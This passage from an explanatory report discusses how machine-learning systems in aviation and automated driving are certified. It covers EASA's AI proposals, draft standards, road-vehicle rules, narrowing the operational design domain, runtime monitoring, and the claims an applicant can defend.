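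No method measured completeness directly. Most were designed for other purposes, and none could isolate even some of the influencing factors. The experiments with speech data gave no helpful results. Galibert and colleagues call the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and conclude that it needs rigorous expert analysis, but they still found the methods useful for structuring an assessment and dismissed only a few.

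EASA had expected MLEAP's final report to supply criteria for how and when to use these methods. The report gave a general procedure, in which the ODD guides data collection and the trained network's errors show where to collect more, but no numerical threshold for judging a data set complete. Its case studies also set modest performance targets, such as 95% accuracy in detecting damage. This may be adequate for a tool that assists an inspector, but it is far less strict than the rates in the rules for flight-critical systems.

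Teams can differ even on which operating conditions need to be covered. *PyCASX*, an open-source library, includes networks for vertical and horizontal collision avoidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a procedure that produced a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for this use case than earlier procedures did. A data set that fully covers the coarser ODD may leave cells empty in the finer one, even though the system is the same.

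### Rules and standards in progress

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers data-driven systems and includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

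The main change is in legal form, from a concept paper to draft specifications. EASA's plan for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on Issue 02, so the objectives above are the starting point. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA was moving towards requirements specific to each area.

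EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or be absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters, reports that EASA now openly accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system, because there are too many possible inputs, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty bounded and managed. If the essay is accurate, EASA does not require proof of complete coverage.

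According to the same essay, EASA proposes to treat the ODD as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. An engineer who cannot explain which rule produced an output can at least show that the system was operating under declared conditions. A complete declaration therefore matters more, because a missing parameter weakens both the coverage figure and the substitute for traceability.

As of early December 2026, applicants are still waiting for the industry standard ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983, to be published. It is meant to describe how to develop and certify aircraft and ground equipment that uses machine learning. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, which set standards for the aerospace industry, has worked on the subject since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) then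 listed the standard as still in development, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### What road-vehicle rules accept

The automotive standard ISO 21448 explicitly addresses conditions nobody has thought of. It concerns hazards that arise without any broken part, such as glare blinding a working camera. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They improve or restrict the system to deal with the known hazardous ones, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road driving.

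The standard accepts that some unknown hazardous scenarios will remain. Developers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, for instance by showing that crashes will be no more frequent than with human drivers. They can use the zero-failure bound to convert this target into a distance to drive without a failure. Their claim is then that failures are rare, and it has the weaknesses described earlier, above all that it depends on the test driving being representative.

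UN Regulation No. 157, for cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention, sets a different kind of criterion. The car must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When another car cuts in, the regulation gives a formula for what counts as preventable. If the car in front is slower by *v* metres per second, the automated car has to avoid a crash whenever the time to collision exceeds

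*v*/12 + 0.35 seconds,

provided that the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a speed difference of 36 km/h, the limit is about 1.2 seconds.

This requirement applies to a continuous range of speeds and distances, so it amounts to a correctness claim. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety documentation and test the car on a track and on public roads, but each test checks one point in that range, so the evidence is still a sample.

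China's GB 44721-2026 sets mandatory safety requirements for automated driving systems. Its predecessor from 2024 was voluntary.

### Narrowing the ODD

An applicant who cannot cover the ODD can declare a smaller one. If a system has twenty parameters and the applicant restricts eleven of them to a single interval each, the number of cells falls from 10<sup>20</sup> to a billion, and testing every cell takes 12 days instead of three billion years. The system is then less useful. It might be, for example, a camera approved only for dry runways in daylight with no other aircraft in view.

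Narrowing the operating conditions also helps support a claim that failures are rare, because it removes the failures outside the new boundary. But designers who set the boundary to exclude failures they have already found need new runs. Suppose a million runs contain eight failures, all with more than 6 mm of rain an hour, and the designers lower the rainfall limit to 6 mm. The remaining runs contain no failures partly because the designers chose the limit to exclude them, and the zero-failure bound does not account for that choice.

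The restriction works only if the aircraft stays within it. Some limits are easy to enforce, such as a minimum height of the sun, because the sun's height can be calculated from the date, time and position. Others depend on measurements that can be wrong.

### Monitoring the limits in operation

*Runtime monitoring* checks during operation whether the system is still inside its operational design domain (ODD) and hands control to a pilot or a simpler system if it is not. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a study by EASA and the company Daedalean, states that performance guarantees hold only if the inputs in use fit the distribution identified during development. Its example is a network that spots other aircraft in camera images.

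An applicant can include the monitor's errors in the calculation. If conditions leave the ODD in a share *q* of approaches and the monitor misses a share *m* of these, then

failure probability ≤ failure probability inside the ODD + *q* × *m*,

assuming that the fallback works whenever the monitor calls on it. With a million clean runs inside the ODD, *q* = 1/1,000 and *m* = 1%, the limit is 3 + 10 = 13 failures per million approaches. Further tests inside the ODD could lower this only to 10, so improving the monitor would be a better use of the money.

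Estimating *m* is difficult for conditions that are missing from the parameter list. For example, a rain sensor will not detect a fogged lens. A second network can check for images that differ from the training data. EASA mentions such a discriminator, which should assign a high probability to data from the right distribution and a low probability to other data. But testers need examples of that other data to measure how often the discriminator fails, and the space outside the ODD is even larger than the space inside.

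A monitor of this kind also cannot detect a failure region inside the ODD. If the camera loses track of the runway when it is raining and the sun is between 11.0 and 11.2 degrees, every condition is still within its declared limits. Catching that failure requires a check on the output, such as a comparison with the position from satellite navigation.

Authorities increasingly expect evidence from operation as well. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect unexpected behaviour, declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. The essay on Proposed Issue 03 describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to collect data. If the system's output does not affect the flight, these runs can follow the true operational profile without putting passengers at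 risk.

### Claims an applicant can defend

The first three claims in the table use the runway camera example, with its three parameters and 1,000 cells. The last two use a system with few inputs, for which they are more realistic. All five assume that the tested or proved version is the one in use.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Assumptions it needs | Wording an applicant could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
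| Tests have exercised every cell | A record of at least one run in each cell | The intervals and any excluded cells are justified, and the parameter list is complete enough for the purpose | "We ran the camera at least once in each of the 1,000 cells in the test plan. This does not show correct behaviour throughout a cell." |
| Tests have exercised every *t*-way combination | A covering array of strength *t*, checked by a program | To rule out faults as well: failures need at most *t* of the listed values, the order of events does not matter, and the pass/fail check is reliable | "Every combination of the listed values of any two parameters occurred in at least one run, and all runs passed." |
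| The failure probability is below a bound | Enough clean, independent runs, or a correctly reweighted sample that includes plain runs | The runs follow the operational profile, the simulator is accurate, and testers recognise every failure | "With 95% confidence, this release fails in fewer than three approaches per million under the stated operational profile." |
| No failure exists anywhere in a box | A formal proof, or tested safety margins together with a proven limit on their slope | The proof tool is sound, its model matches the installed system, and the proved property captures what is safe | "For every input in the stated box, the network's output meets requirement R. A separate program has checked the proof." |
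| No failure exists in the ODD | Proofs that together cover the whole ODD, including how the system and its surroundings affect each other over time | All the assumptions for a single box, a complete parameter list, correct models of sensors, vehicle and people, and operation only inside the ODD | "Under the listed assumptions, the system meets requirement R throughout the ODD. We monitor the assumptions marked M in operation and justify the others separately." |
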